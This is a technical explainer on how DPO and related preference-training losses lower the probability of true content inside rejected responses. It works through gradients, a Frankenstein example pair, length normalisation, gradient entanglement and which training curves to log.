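# How preference training suppresses correct content in rejected responses

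## What preference training does to a rejected response

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each prompt is paired with a chosen response and a rejected response, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers use it on models that already write fluently, to improve tone, helpfulness, safety and, more recently, reasoning. The rejected response is usually a complete answer with both true and faulty sentences, and the common methods lower the probability of the whole text. Collateral suppression is a fall in the probability of correct content caused by its presence in rejected responses.

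### Tokens, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ as the product of these token probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

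$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_k$ is the token at position $k$, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02.

Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example answers to raise the log-probability of every token in them. Unlike SFT, preference training also uses rejected responses, each paired with a preferred one. These pairs come from several sources.

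Human annotators may compare two answers and mark the better one, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers then reduce this rating to a win or loss. Another language model can do the judging instead. In mathematics, a program can check final answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For instructions with a checkable condition, a developer can prompt a model once with the condition and once without it. Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g; the rejected poem ignores this rule but is otherwise serviceable. None of these labels shows where the rejected response goes wrong, and Lambert describes the chosen response as better than the alternatives but not necessarily correct.

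Some developers build preference pairs without judging the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The developers filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, reasoning that an incorrect answer may supply a useful contrast. But the small model scored 55.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so a good share of its rejected answers to factual prompts are probably right. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that surface features such as formatting can predict which response in a fixed pairing like this is the chosen one, whatever its quality. Training one small model on judged responses from many generators raised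 its benchmark average by 4.80 points, while training it on fixed pairings lowered it by 0.14.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how much of the rejected material was true. They trained a model on a small collection of documents and asked it questions about them. Each preference pair used the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, a judge model found that the two responses agreed on the facts. This share is specific to a setting in which the model already knew much of the material. In a dataset of wrong mathematical solutions, by contrast, none of the rejected responses has a correct final answer, though many of their steps can be correct.

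Preference pairs remain common in the training pipelines of 2026. Olmo 3 places preference training between SFT and reinforcement learning, with 200,000 prompts for its reasoning models and about 260,000 for its chat models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also puts it straight after SFT. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports over 200,000 pairs, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100,000 for writing, instruction following and safety. Some runs use far fewer, such as the 1,150 pairs of tool-use decisions in *Davinci-Tool* (2026). *Ministral 3* (2026) describes sampling fresh pairs from the current model as training proceeds, after SFT for the instruct versions and after reinforcement learning for the reasoning versions.

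Other developers use comparisons without a stored rejected response. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward for reinforcement learning comes from a judge model's pairwise comparisons of responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning when a program can check the results.

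### The DPO loss and its gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train a model on preference pairs. Developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly without moving far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO keeps a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

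The derivation is short. The policy that best solves the RLHF problem has a known form: the reference probability of each response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison between two responses to the same prompt involves only the difference of their rewards, so the prompt term drops out. What remains is the margin, the amount by which the chosen response $y_c$ has gained more log-probability than the rejected response $y_r$:

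$$m=g(y_c)-g(y_r),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-ratio for one response, which is the log-probability it has gained since preference training began.

The loss for one pair, and its gradient, are

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)$$

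where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is one half at the start, when the two models are identical and the margin is zero. It shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair that the model already separates well has less influence.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the optimal model closer to the reference model. In the gradient, this means the push on the responses fades at a smaller margin $m$. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops from 0.5 to 0.12 when the margin reaches 20 with $\beta=0.1$, but a margin of 4 is enough with $\beta=0.5$.

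The rejected response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its part of the gradient is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,k}\mid x,\,y_{r,<k})$$

The factor in front of the sum has no index $k$. It depends on the whole pair because the label does. At the start of a run with $\beta=0.1$, every token in the rejected response gets an explicit penalty of 0.05, whether it is a comma, a correct name or the mistake that made the response lose the comparison.

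Equal penalties on the tokens of a rejected response lower their log-probabilities by different amounts. When a model assigns a token probability $p$, the slope of its log-probability with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$, so the same small change in score affects a token at 0.99 much less than one at 0.05. The tokens also share the network's parameters, so an update from one token changes the probabilities of the others.

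Common variants keep the penalty uniform within a response. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a run that divides each response's log-ratio by its length, with $\beta=5$. Before the factor $\sigma$, the penalty per token is 0.05 in a 100-token response and 0.01 in a 500-token response. The Ministral developers replaced the hard win-or-loss label with the judge's estimated probability that each response is the better one. In the usual cross-entropy form of this loss, a 60 percent preference cuts the initial push to a fifth of normal, equally for every token in the response.

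### The Frankenstein pair

Suppose a prompt asks for a few facts about the novel *Frankenstein*. The chosen response is "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It was first published in 1818. Shelley was born in London in 1797." The rejected response is the same text with 1831 in place of 1818. The mistake is plausible because a revised edition came out in 1831. The rest of the rejected response is true.

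| Part | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It was first published in | identical |
| Date | 1818 | 1831 (wrong) |
| Later shared content | Shelley was born in London in 1797. | same words, after a different date |

(Some tokenizers split years into digits. The shared opening then runs on through "18", and the responses part at the third digit.)

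DPO puts the same explicit penalty on the true words "London" and "1797" in the rejected response as on "1831". It also raises the probability of those true words in the chosen response. The two effects cancel in the shared opening, where the preceding text is identical, but may not fully cancel in later shared content, which follows 1818 in one response and 1831 in the other.

The loss depends only on the total log-probability of each response. Suppose an update lowers the rejected response's log-probability by 3. It might do this by making "1831" about twenty times less likely, or by leaving the probability of "1831" unchanged and making the true sentence about Shelley's birth that follows it about twenty times less likely. The loss is the same in both cases if the chosen response's log-probability is the same.

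The penalty on the birth sentence directly applies only when that sentence follows a wrong publication date. A model could in principle learn to avoid the sentence only in that context, and its answer to a user who asked for Shelley's birth year would not change. How much collateral suppression matters in practice depends largely on how far it spreads to other contexts, which is an empirical question.

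A theoretical result offers some reassurance. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A response that is equally common among chosen and rejected responses has a ratio of one and gets no penalty relative to the reference model. But the formula applies to whole responses at the exact minimum of the loss. A real dataset usually has only a few responses to each prompt, and in this pair the sentence about Shelley's birth is never a response on its own.

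### Less likely, harder to recall, more often false

People who complain about DPO's side effects often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the chosen response becomes less likely, that a known fact becomes harder to recall, and that the model outputs more falsehoods.

Comparing the log-probability of the chosen Frankenstein text under the trained model and the reference model shows whether training made that text less likely. Lambert notes that in DPO both responses can lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss improves. This drop does not establish that the model has forgotten anything, because a rewording such as "Frankenstein, by Mary Shelley, came out in 1818" may have gained the probability that the original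 wording lost.

Recall needs questions. A developer can ask both models when Shelley was born, in several wordings and without the training prompt, and score the answers. Benchmark results from *Olmo 3* illustrate why broad claims about lost knowledge need this kind of evidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, scores rose between SFT and DPO:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model, after reinforcement learning |
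|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| 7B chat | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| 32B chat | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

These figures are evidence against a general loss of recall from preference training in those runs. PopQA does not single out the facts that the rejected responses contained, so recall of those facts could still have fallen. The figures also show that testing each stage is useful, because anyone who compared only the SFT and final versions of the 7B chat model would have seen a drop and might have attributed it to DPO.

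Yamamoto and Kawahara distinguish storing knowledge from eliciting it, because a model that fails a question may still hold the answer. In their experiments, standard DPO, which trained against every rejected response, did not improve accuracy on the stored material. Their modified version, which did not train against factually correct rejected responses, improved that accuracy. It also reversed the direction of training on pairs containing those responses to cancel differences in style, so the comparison does not measure the harm from suppression alone.

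A model can state more falsehoods without losing any knowledge. Asked when an obscure novel came out, it might have answered before training that it did not know, and afterwards give a wrong year. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two model families, Zephyr and Tülu 3, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and Tülu 3 through reinforcement learning as well. It found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning multiplied the volume of confident errors by up to 13.7. However, comparing checkpoints measures the combined effect of everything in a training stage, so it can't isolate the effect of rejected responses. The DPO stage also introduces new chosen responses and a new style of answering, and any of these could make a model answer where it used to decline.

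A test for new falsehoods therefore has to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, since a model that attempts more questions can get more right and more wrong. If the reference model gave 1797 as Shelley's birth year and the trained model replies that it does not know, recall has worsened but no new falsehood has appeared. If the trained model replies 1798, recall has worsened and a new falsehood has appeared.

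## Working out which tokens the loss pushes down

DPO pushes down the tokens in the rejected response, but it also pushes up any of them that occur in the chosen response. A token's net coefficient is the total factor by which the loss multiplies its log-probability, counting both responses. The signs here follow the margin, so a positive coefficient means a direct push up and a negative one means a direct push down.

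### Why the shared opening cancels

The cancellation depends on DPO treating tokens equally, which *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls "isotropic scaling". Apart from the common factor, every chosen token counts as +1 and every rejected token as −1.

Split each response into the shared opening $o$ and a remainder, $c$ for the chosen response and $r$ for the rejected one. The log-ratio $g$ of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its parts, so the margin is

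$$m=\big[g(o)+g(c\mid o)\big]-\big[g(o)+g(r\mid o)\big]=g(c\mid o)-g(r\mid o)$$

The opening drops out of the margin, and therefore out of the loss and its gradient.

The two $g(o)$ terms are equal because a language model computes each token's probability only from the text before it. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) uses this property to save computation. The prompt produces identical activations (the network's intermediate values) in both sequences, so a program needs to compute them only once. The activations are also identical for any opening the two responses share. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, is an exception. If it switches off different parts for the two sequences, the terms differ slightly and cancel only on average.

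For the Frankenstein pair, leaving out the common factor, the coefficients are:

| Tokens | Text before them | Net coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It was first published in | same in both responses | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1818 | the opening | +1 |
| 1831 | the opening | −1 |
| Shelley was born in London in 1797. | the opening and 1818 | +1 |
| Shelley was born in London in 1797. | the opening and 1831 | −1 |

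So plain DPO doesn't directly push the statement that Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* up or down. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies models that extract information as JSON records, where the correct and incorrect records often differ in a single label. It points out that if a model gives a correct token in the opening a low probability, DPO does nothing directly to raise it. Some developers mask the opening so it can't contribute to the gradient, as *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes. That mask is redundant in plain DPO, but it can matter in the length-normalised losses below.

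### What happens after the responses diverge

The two dates compete for the same position after the same text. A model turns a score for each possible token, called a logit, into a probability, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to those logits is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z}=e_y-p$$

where $z$ is the list of logits, $p$ is the list of probabilities, and $e_y$ has a one in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the gradient for 1831 from the gradient for 1818 removes $p$, which leaves $e_{1818}-e_{1831}$. DPO therefore raises the logit of 1818, lowers the logit of 1831 by the same amount, and directly changes no other year's logit.

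Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect on the log-probabilities in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. To first order, the log-probability of the correct date, 1818, rises in proportion to $1-p_{1818}+p_{1831}$. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for 1818 and 0.3 for 1831, the correct date gains 0.7 and the wrong one loses 1.3 on the same scale, which is the contrast the developer wanted to teach.

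The sentence about Shelley's birth is harder to analyse because it follows two different texts. The two pushes don't stay separate, because a real model uses the same weights to produce the logits in both contexts.

Yuan and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the updates from the two contexts act on the same logits at each position. The direct pushes on the word "London" are then $e_{\text{London}}-p^{c}$ from the chosen response and $e_{\text{London}}-p^{r}$ from the rejected one, where $p^c$ and $p^r$ are the model's probabilities in each context. Their difference is

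$$(e_{\text{London}}-p^{c})-(e_{\text{London}}-p^{r})=p^{r}-p^{c}$$

The formula no longer contains the word itself, only the gap between the model's predictions in the two contexts. Suppose the model gives "London" a probability of 0.9 after the correct date and 0.8 after the wrong one, with a single alternative taking the rest. The update lowers the logit of "London" and raises the alternative's, each in proportion to the gap of 0.1. The log-probability of "London" falls by 0.02 after the correct date and by 0.04 after the wrong one, on the same scale as the 0.7 gain for "1818". About 35 such tokens would cancel the gain on the date, and with more than that the chosen response as a whole would lose probability.

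This result depends on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues adopted from earlier work. They assume that at every later position, the model gives the shared token at least as much probability in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and every other token at most as much. If the predictions are identical in both contexts, the update is zero. If the model gives "London" a higher probability after the wrong date, the word's probability rises in both responses.

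The assumption is plausible for many pairs, but the size of the gap will vary a lot. Shelley's birthplace has little to do with the date of her novel, so the two probabilities may be almost the same. A mathematical solution that contains an error followed by correct working is more likely to produce a wide gap, because the correct line is an unlikely continuation of the error.

True content that appears only in the rejected response has no such offset. If the rejected response also mentioned that Shelley's mother was Mary Wollstonecraft, and the chosen response did not, each token stating that fact would have a coefficient of −1.

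### Length normalisation and one-sided weights

SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token instead of the total. Before the factors common to both responses, each chosen token has the coefficient $1/|y_c|$ and each rejected token $-1/|y_r|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. A token in the shared opening therefore has the net coefficient

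$$\frac{1}{|y_c|}-\frac{1}{|y_r|}$$

In the Frankenstein pair, both responses have the same length, so the opening still cancels. Now suppose the chosen response has another true sentence, making it 30 tokens long, while the rejected one has 20. The opening's coefficient becomes 1/30 − 1/20 = −1/60, so the loss pushes down the statement that Mary Shelley wrote the novel. If the rejected response is longer, the sign changes and the loss pushes the opening up.

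| Loss | Chosen-only token | Rejected-only token | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Length-normalised, 30 chosen and 20 rejected tokens | +1/30 | −1/20 | −1/60 |
| Length-normalised, 20 chosen and 30 rejected tokens | +1/20 | −1/30 | +1/60 |
| DPO with a weight $w$ on rejected tokens only | +1 | −$w$ | 1 − $w$ |

A coefficient of −1/60 is small, but developers pair length normalisation with a much larger $\beta$. With the lengths above and the $\beta=5$ of the *Limite 1B* run, every opening token would start with a net penalty of 0.042, close to the 0.05 that a rejected token gets in plain DPO with $\beta=0.1$.

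A nonzero coefficient also lets the loss fall without any change in how the model separates the two responses. With a ten-token opening and a coefficient of −1/60, the model can raise the normalised margin by 0.1 by lowering each opening token's log-probability by 0.6, without learning anything about dates.

A method's name does not always show which case applies. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, originally used total log-probabilities, so the shared opening cancelled. Yuan and colleagues note that the IPO implementation in TRL, a widely used training library, averages over tokens. In TRL, the opening therefore has the length-dependent coefficient.

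Down-weighting rejected tokens has the opposite effect to lengthening the chosen response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each rejected token's term by a weight $w$ between zero and one and leaves the chosen tokens at one. An opening token that both responses share then has a net coefficient of $1-w$, which is 0.7 at $w=0.3$. Because this raises the shared opening's probability, the method behaves partly like SFT on that text. Its effect on known facts may come partly from this extra support and partly from the lighter penalty, and a comparison with plain DPO does not separate the two.

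The same calculation works for other losses. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors that 13 objectives apply to the whole chosen and rejected log-probabilities. If an objective treats all tokens in a response alike, the net coefficient of the opening is the chosen factor minus the rejected factor. For CPO, which adds a term for the likelihood of the chosen response with weight $\lambda$, this difference is $\lambda$, so the opening's probability rises.

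For some objectives the coefficient changes during training. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) propose a loss whose chosen factor is one and whose rejected factor is $\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. When training begins, this ratio is one and the opening cancels, as in DPO. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 2, the ratio is 0.14 and the opening has a net coefficient of +0.86.

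### Confident tokens receive little direct push

The coefficient is only part of the direct push on a token. The rest is the gradient $e_y-p$. Dutulescu and colleagues derive its L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The token's own entry is the slope $1-p$ from the previous section. The entries for all other tokens are the negatives of their probabilities, which together contribute another $1-p$:

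$$\lVert e_y-p\rVert_1=(1-p)+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j=2(1-p)$$

At a probability of 0.99 the size is 0.02, and at 0.4 it is 1.2, or 60 times as large. The direct effect on the token's log-probability differs even more, because a step along the gradient changes the log-probability in proportion to the gradient's squared length. With one alternative token, the squared length is 0.0002 at 0.99 and 0.72 at 0.4, or 3,600 times as large.

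These gradients are with respect to the logits, but training changes the network's parameters, and two tokens with the same probability can have parameter gradients of different sizes. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that the parameter gradients in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also shrank as the model's confidence in the token grew, so the logit calculation is a reasonable guide to which tokens the penalty affects most.

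Consider the rejected Frankenstein response from the date onwards, with made-up but plausible probabilities:

| Rejected token | Probability | Size of logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Shelley | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| born | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| London | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| in | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 1797 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| full stop | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The wrong date has the largest single gradient but accounts for only about a quarter of the total. The rest falls on the true sentence, mostly on choices of wording, such as beginning with "Shelley" instead of "She". The two tokens that state the facts together account for 11 percent. A token's low probability can reflect either uncertainty about a fact or the many ways of phrasing it, and the gradient is the same size in both cases.

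The facts most at risk are therefore those that the model gets right with moderate confidence. The loss puts almost no direct push on a famous author's name with a probability of 0.99, whichever response contains it, but a large one on a minor author's birth year with a probability of 0.4. If another year has a probability of 0.35, a modest fall in the correct year's probability is enough to change the model's most likely answer. In a memorised quotation, the first words are probably more at risk than the later ones, because each word makes the rest more predictable.

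High confidence protects a token less over a long training run. If the token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9, its gradient becomes ten times as large, so any decline makes the next direct push stronger.

DPO pushes harder on unlikely tokens than some other training methods do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning with an objective that uses the token's probability $p$ instead of its log-probability. The push on the token's own logit is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, rather than $1-p$ as in DPO. When $p$ is 0.99, both pushes are about 0.01. When $p$ is 0.05, DPO's push is 0.95 and the other is about 0.05. DPO keeps pushing down tokens that are already unlikely until the margin of the whole pair is large.

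### Gradient entanglement

The change in a whole response's probability depends on both the direct push on its tokens, described above, and how the updates from the two responses interact in the shared parameters. The change in one response's probability therefore depends on the gradient of the other, which Yuan and colleagues named gradient entanglement.

Write $u_c$ and $u_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by

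$$\Delta\theta=C\,(u_c-u_r),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. An inner product $\langle a,b\rangle$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results, so it is positive when they point in similar directions. This gives

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert u_c\rVert^2-\langle u_c,u_r\rangle\big)$$

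$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle u_c,u_r\rangle-\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big)$$

The chosen response's log-probability rises only if the inner product $u_c \cdot u_r$ is smaller than $\lVert u_c\rVert^2$. The margin changes by $C\lVert u_c-u_r\rVert^2$, which can't be negative, so the loss for that pair improves whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely.

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one. Leaving out $C$, the changes are:

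| Inner product | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +5 | −10 | +15 |
| 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 5, with the two norms swapped | +4 | +1 | +3 |

With an inner product of 5 between the two gradients, both responses become less likely while the margin grows. Swapping the gradient norms makes both more likely, and raising the probability of the rejected response would be a serious problem in safety training. When the two gradients are similar enough, both probabilities rise if the chosen response has the larger gradient and fall if the rejected one does.

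Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one. The logit calculation suggests that this happens because less probable tokens have larger gradients, and training keeps making the rejected response less probable. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected gradients usually point in similar directions in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Both conditions for the chosen and rejected probabilities to fall together therefore seem common.

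Chen and colleagues also express the condition as a range for the ratio of the chosen factor to the rejected factor in the loss. In the case with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if the ratio is between 1.25 and 1.8. DPO fixes the ratio at 1, just below this range. At a ratio of 1.5, the chosen response would change by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5. The range narrows as the gradients' directions become more similar, and it closes when they are the same.

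Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several losses on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences. DPO lowered the log-probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. Four losses that add a term for the chosen response's likelihood raised that response's log-probability. This fits the theory, because the extra term increases the chosen factor and does not change the rejected one.

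### Similar responses and single tokens

Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, but where they differ matters. For a model in which only the last layer learns, the inner product of two token gradients is a product of two simpler ones:

$$\langle \nabla\log p_y,\nabla\log p'_{y'}\rangle=\langle h,h'\rangle\,\langle e_y-p,\;e_{y'}-p'\rangle$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the network's internal representations of the two contexts, and $p$ and $p'$ are its predictions there. The inner product is positive for the same token in two similar contexts and usually negative for two different tokens in the same context. Yuan and colleagues worked out the case where the responses are single tokens and the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ candidates. The inner product is then $-\lVert h\rVert^2/M$, so the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls.

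They tested these predictions by training GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, to label the sentiment of tweets. The rejected response always gave the opposite label, and the four datasets differed only in the words around it:

| Dataset | Chosen response |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. |

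The chosen response became more likely only in the single-token dataset. Its likelihood fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one. The similarity between the two responses' gradients soon turned negative for single tokens and was higher with longer suffixes. Since the label and the task stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that later shared content can make a chosen response less likely.

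This is weaker evidence for the exact condition. Yuan and colleagues report that the measured gradients met their condition in both suffix datasets, so the formula predicted that the log-probability of the chosen response would rise, but it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The inner product helped to rank these datasets, but anyone using it to forecast whether a particular response's log-probability will fall should check the forecast against the measured log-probabilities.

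They also compared gradients token by token in an example from the fourth dataset. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical tokens were much more alike, in some cases almost the same. The response-level inner product hides this contrast because it adds up every pairing of a chosen token with a rejected one. Two ten-token responses have 100 such pairings, and only one matches "positive" with "negative", so the total can be large and positive even when those two gradients point in opposing directions.

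High gradient similarity between identical tokens does not by itself show that DPO suppresses them. Both responses open with "It has a", so the gradients for those tokens are identical and cancel. Yuan and colleagues conclude that tokens which do not distinguish the responses cause entanglement, but only the tokens after the label do so directly.

### Indirect changes and the claim about shared tokens

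An opening with a net coefficient of zero can still lose probability. Yuan and colleagues analysed responses that are identical except for their last token. Let $A$ be the summed gradient of the opening, and $b_c$ and $b_r$ the gradients of the two final tokens. Since $u_c=A+b_c$ and $u_r=A+b_r$, the update is $C(b_c-b_r)$ and contains nothing from the opening. The opening's log-probability nevertheless changes by

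$$C\,\langle A,\;b_c-b_r\rangle$$

This change is a side effect of training on the final token, which updates weights that also produce the opening. It can be positive or negative, and it is the same for both responses because they share the opening. It can be larger when the opening is longer because it sums over more tokens. Suppose the chosen final token's own change is +1 and the rejected one's is −1, again leaving out $C$, and the opening changes by −1.5. The chosen response then falls by 0.5 and the rejected one by 2.5, even though the chosen final token has become more likely.

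The claim that DPO penalises all shared tokens is therefore wrong about the direct push on a shared opening, and only sometimes right about later shared content. Xiao and colleagues argue more carefully that the rejected response's gradient grows extremely large as that response becomes very unlikely, and that the chosen response falls because it shares tokens with the rejected one. But the gradient's growth is limited. They write the gradient of the log-probability as $\nabla\pi/\pi$, and the numerator shrinks along with $\pi$. For a single token, the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds 2. If a rejected token's probability falls from 0.9 to almost zero, its gradient grows only tenfold.

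*3D-Properties* (2024) supports this correction. It finds the same explosion when it differentiates with respect to the probability of the whole response, but at the level of single tokens, the chosen and rejected gradients have the same scale. A tenfold imbalance is still enough to lower the probability of later shared content, so the mechanism Xiao and colleagues describe can operate without an explosion.

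Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that the indirect damage often starts at correct tokens. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) examines GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a problem and penalises those that score below the group's average. The paper uses the similarity of the model's internal representations to estimate how much penalising each token in a wrong answer would lower the likelihood of the correct answers. Many of the most damaging tokens belonged to valid steps, including words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in one example. These words fit the correct solutions closely, so pushing them down in the wrong answer also makes the correct answers less likely. The examples do not show how often this happens, and the size of the effect may differ in DPO, which compares a fixed pair of answers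 instead of a group.

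## Reading likelihood curves during training

The net coefficients show which tokens DPO pushes on directly, but changes through shared parameters can outweigh that push. A developer therefore has to measure the probability of correct content as training proceeds to find out how the run affected it.

### What to log

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists four reward metrics that the library records during DPO training: the average chosen reward, the average rejected reward, the average difference between them, and how often the chosen reward is higher. The reward is the log-ratio $g(y)$ multiplied by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, an average chosen reward of −2 means that chosen responses have lost an average of 20 in log-probability, or 0.1 per token for a 200-token response.

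Tools can scale these numbers differently. The sample output in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* lists a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021, although the two rewards differ by 0.0215. Logging the raw log-probabilities under the trained and reference models avoids this confusion.

The standard metrics cover whole responses. Training code computes every token's log-probability before adding them up, so splitting the total into parts costs very little:

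| Part of the response | In the Frankenstein pair | What a fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It was first published in | An indirect change, since the direct pushes of plain DPO cancel here |
| Differing tokens | 1818 and 1831 | The intended lesson for 1831, the opposite for 1818 |
| Later shared content | Shelley was born in London in 1797. (after each date) | Possible collateral suppression |
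| End-of-response token | the marker that closes each response | Longer outputs |

A program can find the shared opening by comparing the two token sequences up to the first mismatch. To find shared content after that, it has to align the remaining text, and counting only matches of, say, five or more tokens excludes stray commas and articles. True content that appears only in the rejected response will be grouped with the mistake among the differing tokens, so a person or a judge model has to label it.

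The end-of-response token needs its own curve because models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers as training goes on (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). A fall in this token's likelihood can lengthen every output without changing the model's knowledge.

Averaging over a whole response can also hide changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) measured the average log-probability at each position in the test responses of UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chat answers. The first tokens were much less probable than the later ones, which far outnumber them. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) tracked tokens at which mathematical solutions go wrong, before and after DPO training that targeted such tokens. At held-out positions,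 tokens with an initial probability of 99.9 percent changed by at most 0.24 percentage points, while tokens that the model had been unsure about became less likely. This agrees with the logit calculation. When a response contains many confident tokens, averaging can therefore dilute a change in a few uncertain ones.

Developers should take the same measurements on held-out pairs. If chosen responses lose probability only in the training set, the effect may be limited to those texts, whereas a fall on both sets suggests a broader change. Developers should also keep the model's numerical precision the same throughout. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Yuan, an independent researcher, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in a compressed 4-bit format and reached an average margin of 7.12. Loading the same trained weights onto the uncompressed model reduced the margin to 2.95.

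### What the patterns show

| Chosen | Rejected | What the curves show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The model separates the pair as intended | Whether true statements in the rejected response became less likely |
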